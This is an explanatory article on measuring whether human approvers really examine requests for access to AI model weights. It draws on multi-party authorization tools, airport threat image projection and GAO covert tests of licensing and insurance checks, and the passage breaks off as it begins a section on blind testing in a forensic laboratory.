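# Testing whether approvers scrutinize requests for access to AI model weights

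## Why a record of approval does not show that anyone looked

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies, or labs, that train the most capable models therefore restrict direct access to the weights, commonly by requiring one or more colleagues to approve an employee's request. Security engineers call this multi-party authorization, or also dual authorization or two-person control when it requires two people. A person entitled to approve or reject requests is an approver, and the number of approvals a request needs is its quorum.

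Requiring approval protects the weights only if approvers examine the requests. An approver who rubber-stamps a request, approving it without examining it, leaves the same log entry as one who spent half an hour checking it.

The research organization RAND (2024) explained why model weights are worth protecting this carefully. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief gets the weights without paying any of it. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's control. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, warns that people with stolen weights could use its models without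 the protections it builds around them.

A lab cannot deny all access to its model weights, because some work needs them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (training it further) and mechanistic interpretability (studying how it works inside). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some interpretability and alignment research needs the parameters themselves, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide. But according to RAND, most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights. A lab can therefore treat direct access as an exception and require each person who wants it to ask.

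### The path of a request

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, committed the company to two-party control, a design in which nobody has standing access and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for time-limited permission, giving a business reason. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this process for model weights. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission later expires automatically.

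Cloud companies sell tools that do the same job for other sensitive operations, and their manuals describe the steps in more detail. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to read one model's weights for two days, and the lab's system works like the one in *How Multi-party approval works*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. When the researcher tries to start the operation, the software puts it on hold, opens an approval session and emails the approvers. Each follows a link to a portal that shows the requester, the operation, the time of the request, the account and region it came from, and the requester's comment. Each approver can approve or reject the request, and not responding counts as rejecting it. The operation runs automatically once enough approvers have approved it to meet the quorum. In a team of five with a quorum of three, it runs on the third approval, even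 if the other two approvers have done nothing.

A request for weights should also include its scope and duration, as does the form in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*. Google's customers use Access Approval to decide whether Google staff may access their data. Each request lists the resource, the reason (such as a support case number), the staff member's location and the time at which access would end. After the decision, the software saves the request in a history log. In the full process, then, the requester submits a written reason with a scope and a duration, the approvers decide, access is released if they approve, and the software logs the request.

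### What the software counts

Release depends only on whether enough valid approvals arrive before the deadline. Google Cloud's log keeps the fields of the request and adds a status and a response time, but no field records whether the approver opened the support case or read the reason. The response time comes closest, but a slow response may only mean that the approver was away. Two of the possible statuses involve no decision by the customer's approvers on that request. A preset policy can approve it, or Google staff can proceed without waiting during a production outage or for a legal request. The log marks the second case as auto-approved.

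Amazon added two checks to its product in early 2026, but an approver who clicks "approve" on everything within seconds of the email arriving passes both. Since February, according to AWS (2026), approvers must enter a six-digit code from an email within ten minutes to vote, which makes it harder for somebody else to vote in their name. In March, AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals, which an administrator can send to confirm that the team is active and reachable. Amazon recommends sending one every 90 days. Its documentation classes an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, or when the approver's login no longer works.

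Enforcing approval in hardware makes approvals harder to forge, but the hardware still counts them whether or not anyone examined the request. A lab can encrypt its weights and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, set to release the key only after enough people approve. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a similar quorum, but it is required for administering the device, such as registering a new control key, and not for ordinary decryption. One administrator makes a proposal, and others approve it by signing a challenge, which is data issued by the device, each with a private key that only that person should hold. In Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*, the approver fetches the challenge, decodes it, signs it with a one-line command and uploads the result. Once there are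 enough signatures, the proposal's status changes to approved. The smallest quorum is two, from a group of at least three.

The signature is strong evidence that someone used a particular key, but it is no evidence that the key's owner read the proposal, because signing works the same whether or not they did. Google Cloud's *Class QuorumParameters (3.11.0)* lists three entries in the data structure that holds the quorum: the required number of approvers, the challenges, and the public keys that have already signed.

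Some designs release the key to the weights without a human decision at that moment. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. It can produce an attestation, which is a signed proof of which code is running inside. Under NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a key goes only to a workload whose attestation shows the approved software image, hardware, runtime and policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights in such an environment from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly. That could greatly reduce the number of requests approvers have to review. But somebody still has to approve the software image and the policy, and the attestation proves only that the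 running code matches what that person approved.

### Four things an approval may lack

Two approvals in a log can fall short of two people's judgement for quite different reasons.

A recorded approval may not have come from an independent second person. Google Cloud warns its customers that no individual should hold enough private keys to make up a quorum, because the device cannot distinguish two people from one person with two tokens. An outside attacker can also supply more than one approval. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a 2020 book by Google engineers, points out that in a large company all the parties to an approval often use the same centrally managed kind of computer, so an attacker who breaks into one can perhaps break into several. The chapter recommends requiring a further confirmation on a separate, hardened phone. Approvers can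 also collude, so the US government's definition of dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, advises organizations to consider rotating the duty.

The second person may be real but not paying attention. This is rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense, and another layer of review does not necessarily fix it. Barrett and colleagues warn that later audits of access can also become rubber stamps unless the people around them value careful auditing.

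An approver may also read every word of a request and still be unable to tell whether it is justified. A request that gives "debugging" as its reason, followed by a ticket number, contains almost nothing to judge. Barrett and colleagues recommend that software check the number against the ticket system, so that requesters cannot enter a random one. They also prefer requests for one small, defined operation, because the approver then knows what they are authorizing. Approving membership of a powerful group authorizes whatever its members later do. Approvers can also misjudge the scope of a smaller request. In Google Cloud's system, for example, approving access to a storage bucket also approves access to every file inside it. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, from the same Google book, conclude that a reviewer who does not know what pitfalls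 to look for is not a sufficient control, and that reviewers need the option to decline or pass on a request they cannot assess.

Finally, an approver may see that a request is wrong and approve it anyway. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who does not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They write that the system is of little value if nobody can say no. They suggest letting approvers escalate a case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Adkins and colleagues propose writing down in advance when access may be refused, so that approvers base a refusal on the policy and not on their opinion of a colleague.

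These four faults need different repairs. Training approvers to read carefully does not help when one person keeps all the keys for a quorum, and a better request form does not help an engineer who is afraid of the requester. But the log looks the same whichever fault let a bad request through.

### The two rates

A request is bad if policy says that approvers must reject it, and proper otherwise. A bad request may come from an outsider using a stolen account, an honest employee who asks for too much, or a dishonest employee. The dishonest employee is a hard case, and the security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Approvers can approve or reject either kind of request, so every decision falls into one of four categories.

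| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Bad request | Caught | Missed |
| Proper request | False rejection | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of bad requests that approvers reject:

catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

Research on airport screening calls it the hit rate. The false-rejection rate is the same calculation on the second row:

false-rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct approvals)

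An approver's rejection rates for bad requests and for proper ones mean little separately. An approver can catch every bad request by rejecting everything, or avoid turning away any proper request by approving everything. If an approver rejects 5% of bad requests and 5% of proper ones, the decisions don't depend on whether a request is proper, however long the approver spends on them. An approver whose scrutiny works rejects a larger share of bad requests than of proper ones. Both rates can be measured for one approver's votes or for the decisions of the whole quorum. The quorum does better than its members only to the extent that they don't all miss the same requests.

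To fill in the top row of the table, a lab needs requests that it knows to be bad. Few of these arise in ordinary work, as an invented lab with illustrative figures shows. The lab has 12 approvers and handles 300 requests a month. Its software sends each request to two approvers, who vote independently, and grants access only if both approve. That makes 600 votes a month, or 50 per approver. The lab plans to make one request in fifty a seeded request, which is a test with a known defect that requires rejection under policy. Seeded requests go into the real queue without the approvers' knowledge. Six of the 300 requests would then be seeded, and each approver would vote on about one of them a month.

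Before the seeding starts, the lab has only its log. Suppose that one real request in 3,000 is bad, a share known as the prevalence, and that the approvers wrongly reject 3% of the proper ones. In symbols, with prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false-rejection rate *f*, the share of requests they reject is

*r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The log gives *r*, which is nearly equal to *f* whatever the value of *c*, because *p* is so small. The lab should expect 1.2 bad requests in a year of 3,600. It will log about 108 rejections, all of them mistakes, if its approvers catch none of the bad requests, and about 109 if they catch them all. Chance alone moves the yearly total by around ten in either direction, so the lab cannot tell from the total whether its approvers catch every bad request or none.

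The lab also can't identify bad approvals by sorting through the log. A bad request that both approvers passed looks like the thousands of other approvals until the theft is discovered, which may never happen. A lab that knows of no bad approvals may have had none, or may have failed to notice them.

That leaves the invented lab with three kinds of measurement. It can send seeded requests and count how many the approvers reject, which estimates the catch rate directly because the lab already knows the right answer to each request. It can check its existing records, chiefly rejections and review times, for signs of whether approvers read the requests. It can also commission a red-team exercise, an authorized simulated attack in which testers try to get a bad request approved and adapt to what the approvers do.

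## Threat image projection: how airports test screeners on the job

Airports have the same measurement problem as the invented lab. Screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon, so an ordinary day's record cannot show whether a screener would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Airports have run this seeded test for decades, and researchers have compared its scores with how well the same screeners catch real weapons.

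The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals in with real ones to make radar operators and factory inspectors more efficient. In the United States, a 1990 law required the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security, and TIP became part of the resulting programme. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, explained that screeners needed TIP because real threats almost never appear, so screeners get no practice at recognizing them. Nearly every alarm turns out to be false, and false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences. Cormier and Fobes therefore expected screeners to become worse at telling threats from harmless objects and more reluctant to raise an alarm. Later experiments confirmed that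 people miss rare targets more often. Even so, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, was not using TIP in 2003, though it planned to activate it fully with many more images.

### From the image library to retraining

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how TIP works at one European airport. The airport used two types of X-ray machine for cabin bags, each with its own library of about 1,000 threat images. At least 600 images in each library showed home-made bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared from four angles, so a library held about 250 different objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

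The software picks a threat image at random and places it at a random position in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports generally do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, and this airport did it to 2.9%. The screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags it would alter.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the projected object, because a bag with a fake gun in its image may also contain a real one. If the software did not insert anything, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners also learn about their misses, because a message appears if they have not reported a projected object within a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual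 screener performance*).

A screener's score is the hit rate, the share of projected objects the screener catches. Airports and authorities often calculate it over six months. Under European Union rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must take remedial training, and at many airports must then pass an image-interpretation test before screening again. In the US, a low monthly TIP score also leads to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). TSA keeps the target score secret.

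### Inserted objects and whole stored bags

When TIP inserts an object into a real bag, it can score screeners only on the bags it has altered. If a screener raises an alarm on an unaltered bag, the software cannot check whether the alarm was a mistake, because the bag may contain a real knife. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of these alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 cabin-bag screeners. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because their system recorded only total rejections, many of which were for oversized liquids or electronics left in bags.

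Another version of TIP avoids this problem by showing a stored image of a whole bag. Screeners of hold baggage (checked suitcases) often work out of sight of the passengers, so they can't tell that a bag on the screen doesn't exist. Checkpoint screeners would notice, because the passenger and the bag are in front of them. For the hold-baggage library that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, police experts chose 64 bombs, and each appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty. The library also held an image of each bag without its bomb, so an alarm on one of these harmless bags is certainly false.

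False alarms matter because a hit rate mixes two things, as Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell threats from harmless objects, and the other is how readily the screener objects when unsure. A common measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Suppose one screener catches 90% of threats and stops 20% of harmless bags, while another catches 80% of threats and stops 10% of harmless bags. Both have a *d′* of about 2.1. The first looks better on hit rate alone, but by this measure the only difference is that the first objects more readily. Several studies have questioned whether *d′* suits X-ray images, and Buser prefers a variant that gives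 the false-alarm rate less weight. But neither version can be calculated from the hit rate alone.

Whole stored bags also produced steadier scores. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates on even-numbered days with their hit rates on odd-numbered days, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For cabin bags with inserted objects, the correlation was 0.33 even after seven months. For hold baggage, where the test images were whole stored bags, the correlation among 74 screeners was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

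Hofer and Schwaninger offered two explanations. First, most cabin-bag screeners scored close to the maximum, so their scores differed little. Second, an inserted object is harder to spot in some bags than in others. One screener may get a bomb in a nearly empty bag and another the same bomb behind a tangle of cables, whereas a stored bag is equally difficult for everyone. The two systems differed in both respects, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

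### How many tests a score needs

Buser and colleagues revisited the question with much more data, using 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 cabin-bag screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. Each event is one projected object shown to a screener.

They measured the reliability of the scores. In the theory they used, a screener's observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from their true scores:

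reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

At a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variation reflects real differences between screeners and 20% is error. Textbooks on testing recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person tested.

Nobody can observe a true score directly, so Buser and colleagues used the split-half method. They sorted each screener's events by time and paired each event with the next. They drew some pairs at random, then randomly assigned one event from each pair to group A and the other to group B. This gave each screener two hit rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between them across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. If the scores were mostly luck, screeners who did well in group A would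 be no more likely than others to do well in group B.

Each group contains only half the events, and a shorter test is less reliable. A formula from 1910, the Spearman–Brown prediction, corrects for length:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. In the first six months of the data, 93 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. With four times as many events (372), the formula gives a reliability of (4 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.90.

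The formula is based on a theory developed for questionnaires and standardized tests, so it might not have worked for TIP, which gives each screener a different random set of images. Buser and colleagues therefore measured reliability directly for various numbers of events, up to 100 per screener, and the results closely matched the formula's predictions. They then used the formula to calculate how many events a screener needs.

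| TIP events needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

The average screener saw 345 events in half a year, enough for a reliability of 0.8 in every period, but many screeners saw fewer. In the eighth half-year, 82% saw fewer than the 324 events needed for 0.8, and none saw the 728 needed for 0.9. By then, more of them were spending part of their time on other work or on machines outside the study. If an airport had used only that half-year's scores to decide who needed retraining, most of its screeners' scores would have been less reliable than the textbooks recommend.

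The number of events needed doubled over the four years because scores approached the maximum. The error in the scores shrank, but the true differences between screeners shrank faster, so error made up a larger share of the remaining variation. Buser and colleagues could not determine why scores rose. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognize the images in the library. The researchers advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

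Reliability measures how well a test separates people from one another, so a test with low reliability can still measure each screener's hit rate precisely. If every screener caught 98% of the projected objects, the test could hardly rank them, but the airport would still know quite accurately that they all caught about 98%. A lab that wants to know whether its approvers catch bad requests needs an accurate catch rate, and it needs high reliability only if it wants to compare approvers with one another.

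### Comparing the scores with real weapons

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-generated guns. Buser and colleagues checked for this with covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. They compared the results of 1,184 such tests, covering about 470 screeners, with each screener's average TIP score from the half-year before and after the test. They adjusted for item type, checkpoint, machine and test difficulty.

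Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher TIP scores did better. When a screener's TIP score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were about 1.46 times as high. The paper's text gives this ratio as 1.481 and its table as 1.463, but the table's figure is better to use because it matches the coefficient in the statistical model. For a screener who would find the item 79% of the time, this increase in odds means finding it about 85% of the time, which is a useful but not large difference. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another.

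Screeners also caught a larger share of the projected objects than of the real ones. TIP scores therefore overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, but they can still help an airport tell stronger screeners from weaker ones or follow their performance over time.

One possible reason is that some projected objects look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from an airport, with at least 12 screeners per image. The screeners rated 24% of the images as visibly flawed. In some, a bomb appeared to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others the object lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged 26% to be unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. In all, 34% of the images had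 at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software had placed the object among loose items in a tray, and 8% when the object was in a bag.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the visible flaws do little to raise the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images, with and without the projected objects, to 83 other screeners. An object at an odd angle was easier to find, probably because it caught the eye, but an object that seemed to pass through another was not. About one image in six had an odd angle. The researchers estimated that without these images, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The contents of the bag mattered far more. The hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers left out images of uncluttered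 bags. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that includes many uncluttered ones in its tests will overestimate its screeners.

Buser and colleagues do not think TIP can replace covert tests, even though TIP scores help predict covert test results. TIP tests only the reading of X-ray images, whereas a covert test can also cover hand searches and pat-downs. Screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may also start to treat a bag as safe once the software has shown that it did not insert anything. Regular covert tests counter this habit by reminding screeners that a threat can be real.

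GAO found that TSA's national TIP data were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, because some airports' software was incompatible or could not upload results automatically, and that TSA had not analysed the data it had for national trends. TSA then improved its data collection, examined several months of results and concluded in 2017 that TIP was good for vigilance but that randomly inserted images did not give it the information it needed to design training. It planned to rely instead on covert tests, intelligence about threats and dedicated image-reading sessions.

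### From bags to access requests

An AI lab can copy the basic design, but not the volume of tests. It can tell approvers that tests exist without telling them which requests are tests, record their votes, and replace any test that almost everybody catches.

In the invented lab, each of the 12 approvers votes on about one seeded request a month, or six in half a year. If those votes were as consistent as the airport's scores in the first half-year, their reliability would be about 0.13 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so nearly all the variation between approvers would be luck. At this rate, an approver would need almost eight years to reach the 93 tests that gave a reliability of 0.7. To reach 93 in half a year, the lab would have to seed nearly a third of the queue, or more than 550 requests. Even if every request were a test, each approver would vote on only 300 in that time, fewer than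 the 345 projected objects that the average screener saw.

The lab therefore shouldn't rank its approvers by their catch rates on seeded requests, or discipline those with the lowest. It can pool the votes to estimate how well the whole team does. After a single miss, it can also go over the request with the approver without concluding that they are worse than the others. Similarly, a TSA screener who misses the item in a covert test must retrain before returning to that duty.

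Approving a request is also a different kind of task from reading an X-ray image. A screener has to find an object and decide whether to stop the bag, and much of the difficulty is in finding the object. Officials at three US airports told GAO that screeners sometimes disagreed about items such as bowling balls, but a bomb is always a reason to stop the bag. In an access request, the reason and scope are written on the form, but the approver has to judge whether the reason justifies the scope. The approver may also have to check facts that are not on the form, such as whether the requester still works on the project.

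Seeded requests are harder to produce than TIP images. TIP software can put any of its objects into any bag, and the screener should always report it. A lab can't add a random defect to a random request in the same way, because what counts as a defect depends on the request. A month of access might be excessive for fixing one bug but reasonable for a long research project. Somebody has to write or check each seeded request to make sure policy clearly requires approvers to reject it.

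The lab can add a defect to a real employee's request, like inserting a threat object into the image of a real bag, or it can invent the whole request, like showing a stored image of a whole bag. Approvers can often ask the requester, whom they may know, about the request, much as checkpoint screeners can see the passenger. An invented request will then fail as a test unless the supposed requester knows about the test. Adding a defect to a real request avoids inventing a project, but the employee may still need the access, so the approvers have to review the original request afterwards, just as a screener looks again at the real bag.

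A lab has less need than an airport for made-up proper requests, which are the equivalent of stored images of harmless bags. The hypothetical lab logs about 108 rejections a year, few enough for someone to read each one and decide whether it was a mistake. An airport could not do that for every bag its screeners stop.

Conversations between approvers can also spoil the measurement. Cormier and Fobes noted that screeners sometimes settled alarms with a supervisor, so the recorded decision was not always one person's. They planned separate tests away from the checkpoint to measure individuals. Approvers who discuss a request before voting may well make a better decision, but their votes are no longer independent. The lab could record such discussions and count the result as a joint decision.

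The lab should probably give feedback later than TIP does. An airport has to tell the screener immediately, because a real bag is waiting for its second look, but a request for weights can usually wait. If the first approver learned straight away that a request was a test, they could tell the second before that person voted. The lab can avoid this by waiting until both have voted. It should also make sure that a seeded request never grants real access, even if both approve it.

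Approvers could also develop the habit that worried Buser and colleagues. An approver who finds a request suspicious might ask the security team whether it is a test, and approve it if told it isn't. But a suspicious request is more worrying if it is real. The security team should refuse to say whether the request is a test, and tell the approver to reject or escalate it as policy requires.

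## Undercover applications and blind test cases in other fields

Approving access to model weights is more like reviewing licence applications than screening airport passengers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has sent false applications to licensing officials for about twenty years. A forensic laboratory and a medical journal have run similar tests on their own experts.

### Licences for companies that did not exist

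The closest precedent concerns radioactive material. Construction companies, hospitals and oil drillers use it in their equipment, but terrorists could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb. To possess dangerous amounts, a US company must apply for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state regulator that has taken over licensing. Regulators sort quantities into five categories, of which categories 1 to 3 are dangerous and category 1 is the most dangerous.

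For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 they mailed nearly identical applications to the NRC and to a state regulator. The NRC had just given examiners 12 screening criteria for new applicants, such as searching for the company on the internet or asking the state whether the applicant was registered. But an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip these steps and write "no" or "not applicable". Asking about registration would probably not have exposed the company, because GAO really had registered it, but a visit would have revealed that it had no office.

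The NRC did not visit the company. Nine days after the investigators mailed the application, an examiner phoned to explain what was wrong with it. Among other things, the company had to certify that it would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to another construction site. The investigators faxed the certification, although they had no office or construction site. According to PBS (2007), an NRC employee also asked to speak to the applicant's boss, so the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes and came back pretending to be the boss. The licence arrived about four weeks after the investigators applied.

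This examiner read the application closely enough to find faults and sent it back for correction, but checked that it was complete without checking whether it was true. An auditor who looked only at the correspondence might have taken this for careful scrutiny.

The state regulator told the other company that it would visit before granting a licence, as it did for every applicant, and GAO withdrew the application. The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it decided what to fix, and in June 2007 it issued further criteria for when to visit or meet an applicant. According to Woodward (2017), in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, the NRC later made visits compulsory for all unknown applicants and stopped assuming that they were acting in good faith.

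GAO tested the stricter rules in 2015 and published the results in *Nuclear Security* (2016). It invented three companies and applied to an NRC office and two state regulators. This time it leased space for each company but left it empty. "We designed our test to fail," the investigators wrote, as quoted in *Operation Radiation*, an article from the security industry association ASIS.

All three regulators visited the site, and two refused a licence. Woodward, who worked at GAO, said they refused partly because the site did not look properly developed and had no visible safety or security equipment. Their other reasons were that the investigator had trouble answering specific questions about the fictitious business and that the regulators could not verify the references or work history.

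The third official asked several questions and got what Woodward called "very general answers", along with repeated assurances that the company took safety and security very seriously. The investigators promised to build the facilities, hire staff and secure the storage areas once they had the licence. The official handed them the licence at the end of the visit.

NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the third regulator worked from essentially the same guidance as the other two. That state let reviewers deliver a licence by hand at the end of a visit, which left no time to check what the applicant had just told them. The state investigated, found that the reviewer had not followed all its procedures, and revoked the licence. The NRC held training sessions on visits and reminded every state regulator not to presume good faith.

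The new rule did help, since both refusals resulted from the visits. But if the NRC had measured compliance by counting visits, it would have scored three out of three. A lab that requires approvers to message the requester before voting could make the same mistake by counting messages.

### Altered and forged licences

GAO also tested the step after approval, in which a supplier had to decide whether a customer's licence was valid. These tests do not measure how carefully the regulator examined the application.

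The 2007 licence allowed five gauges and came on ordinary letter-size paper with a colour seal as a watermark. The investigators altered it to remove the limit, then faxed it to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one offered twice as many gauges as the investigators had asked for, with a volume discount. According to PBS, the investigators were able to order 45. A representative of one supplier explained that his company checked whether the customer had sent the front page of a licence and whether the order exceeded the limit written on it. The company did not ask the NRC whether the limit was genuine.

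In 2015 the investigators used their one genuine licence to get a supplier to commit to selling them a category 3 quantity. Then they altered the manufacturer and model number on the licence and got the same commitment from another supplier. Together the two orders would have made a category 2 quantity. The second supplier failed to spot a false document, but the first was shown a genuine licence, which the regulator had issued by mistake.

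For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators ordered radioactive material from suppliers using forged licences, without applying to a regulator. They set up five shell companies with websites and forged the licences from images they had found on the internet, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two US suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 quantities. An investigator inspected each package on arrival and refused it, so the material never left the control of the supplier or the shipper. GAO also planned to test customs officers, but dropped the plan partly because some foreign suppliers would not use the shipper GAO had vetted.

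The two US suppliers could have phoned the regulator, but the rules required them to do so only for categories 1 and 2. For category 3, a copy of the licence was enough. A foreign supplier did contact the state regulator, although US rules did not require it to and it could lose a sale. The state saw that the licence was false and told the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which contacted GAO. GAO then dropped the purchase.

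In 2016 GAO recommended that the NRC make suppliers verify category 3 licences. In 2022 NRC officials told GAO that they could order this immediately but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. Instead, they were working on a new rule, which they expected to finish at the end of 2023 at the earliest. In March 2024 they still could not say when it would be ready.

A lab's access system can fail in the same way. Suppose two approvers grant a researcher two days with one model, but the software that releases the key reads the model's name and the end date from a ticket the researcher can still edit. The researcher could then change either one, even if the approvers did their job perfectly. Seeded requests would not reveal this flaw, because they test only what approvers decide. A lab that finds it has released weights wrongly should therefore first check what the approvers saw.

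### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

GAO's largest recent covert test is of the federal Marketplace, where Americans buy private health insurance, many with a government subsidy. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the Marketplace, which automatically checks each application against government records of Social Security numbers, income and citizenship, and is supposed to ask for documents when something does not match.

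For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 people. In October 2024, they applied for health insurance for four of them, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. They submitted two applications through HealthCare.gov and two by phone with an insurance broker's help. The Marketplace approved all four, and CMS paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them until the end of the year.

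Some checks worked, but they did not stop the applications. Both website applicants failed the online identity check, which asks questions based on a person's credit report, because invented people don't have one. The Marketplace then cleared them based on forged documents. The brokers' software flagged the other two Social Security numbers as unverified, so the brokers phoned the Marketplace's call centre, and together they got the applications through. In one case the Marketplace reported that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents GAO had sent, although GAO had not sent any. Where the Marketplace did ask for documents, the deadlines fell after the coverage had ended, because GAO had applied so late in the year.

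GAO sought coverage for all 20 people in 2025, including the original four. The Marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application when the broker stopped responding. The Marketplace later cancelled one person's coverage for lack of citizenship documents. The remaining 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

GAO warns that these results are illustrative and cannot be generalized to everyone enrolled. The investigators made up the cases rather than sampling real fraudulent applications, which may be easier or harder to catch. The result of 18 out of 20 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often fraudulent applications succeed or how many enrollees are fraudulent. The results do prove that an application with a number nobody has ever held can get through, and they show how. They reflect the whole process, including software, brokers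 and call-centre staff, so they do not measure how careful any one official was.

The test can't measure a false-rejection rate, because every application was bad. False rejections matter here because people who lose coverage by mistake may go without treatment. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) reports that in 2026 the government cancelled about 760,000 people's plans in an anti-fraud effort and then reinstated some of them. No one can judge from GAO's 20 applicants whether that effort was too strict.

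In August 2025 CMS ended the special enrolment period for people on low incomes, which GAO had used for its first four applicants. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) still found weak checks on whether customers had agreed to what brokers did in their names, and CMS's parent department accepted a recommendation for stronger checks, such as one-time passcodes. *CMS tightens ACA broker access rules before open enrollment* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that CMS introduced new identity and consent requirements for brokers in August 2026. But CMS had also received hundreds of thousands of complaints about unauthorized enrolments and plan changes, so GAO's fictitious applicants were probably not the main reason for these changes.

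### Blind cases in a forensic laboratory

GAO's tests come years apart, but the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has made blind testing part of its routine work. Accredited laboratories must give their analysts proficiency tests every year, but the analysts know when they are taking one. In 2015 the center began adding mock cases to the real caseload.

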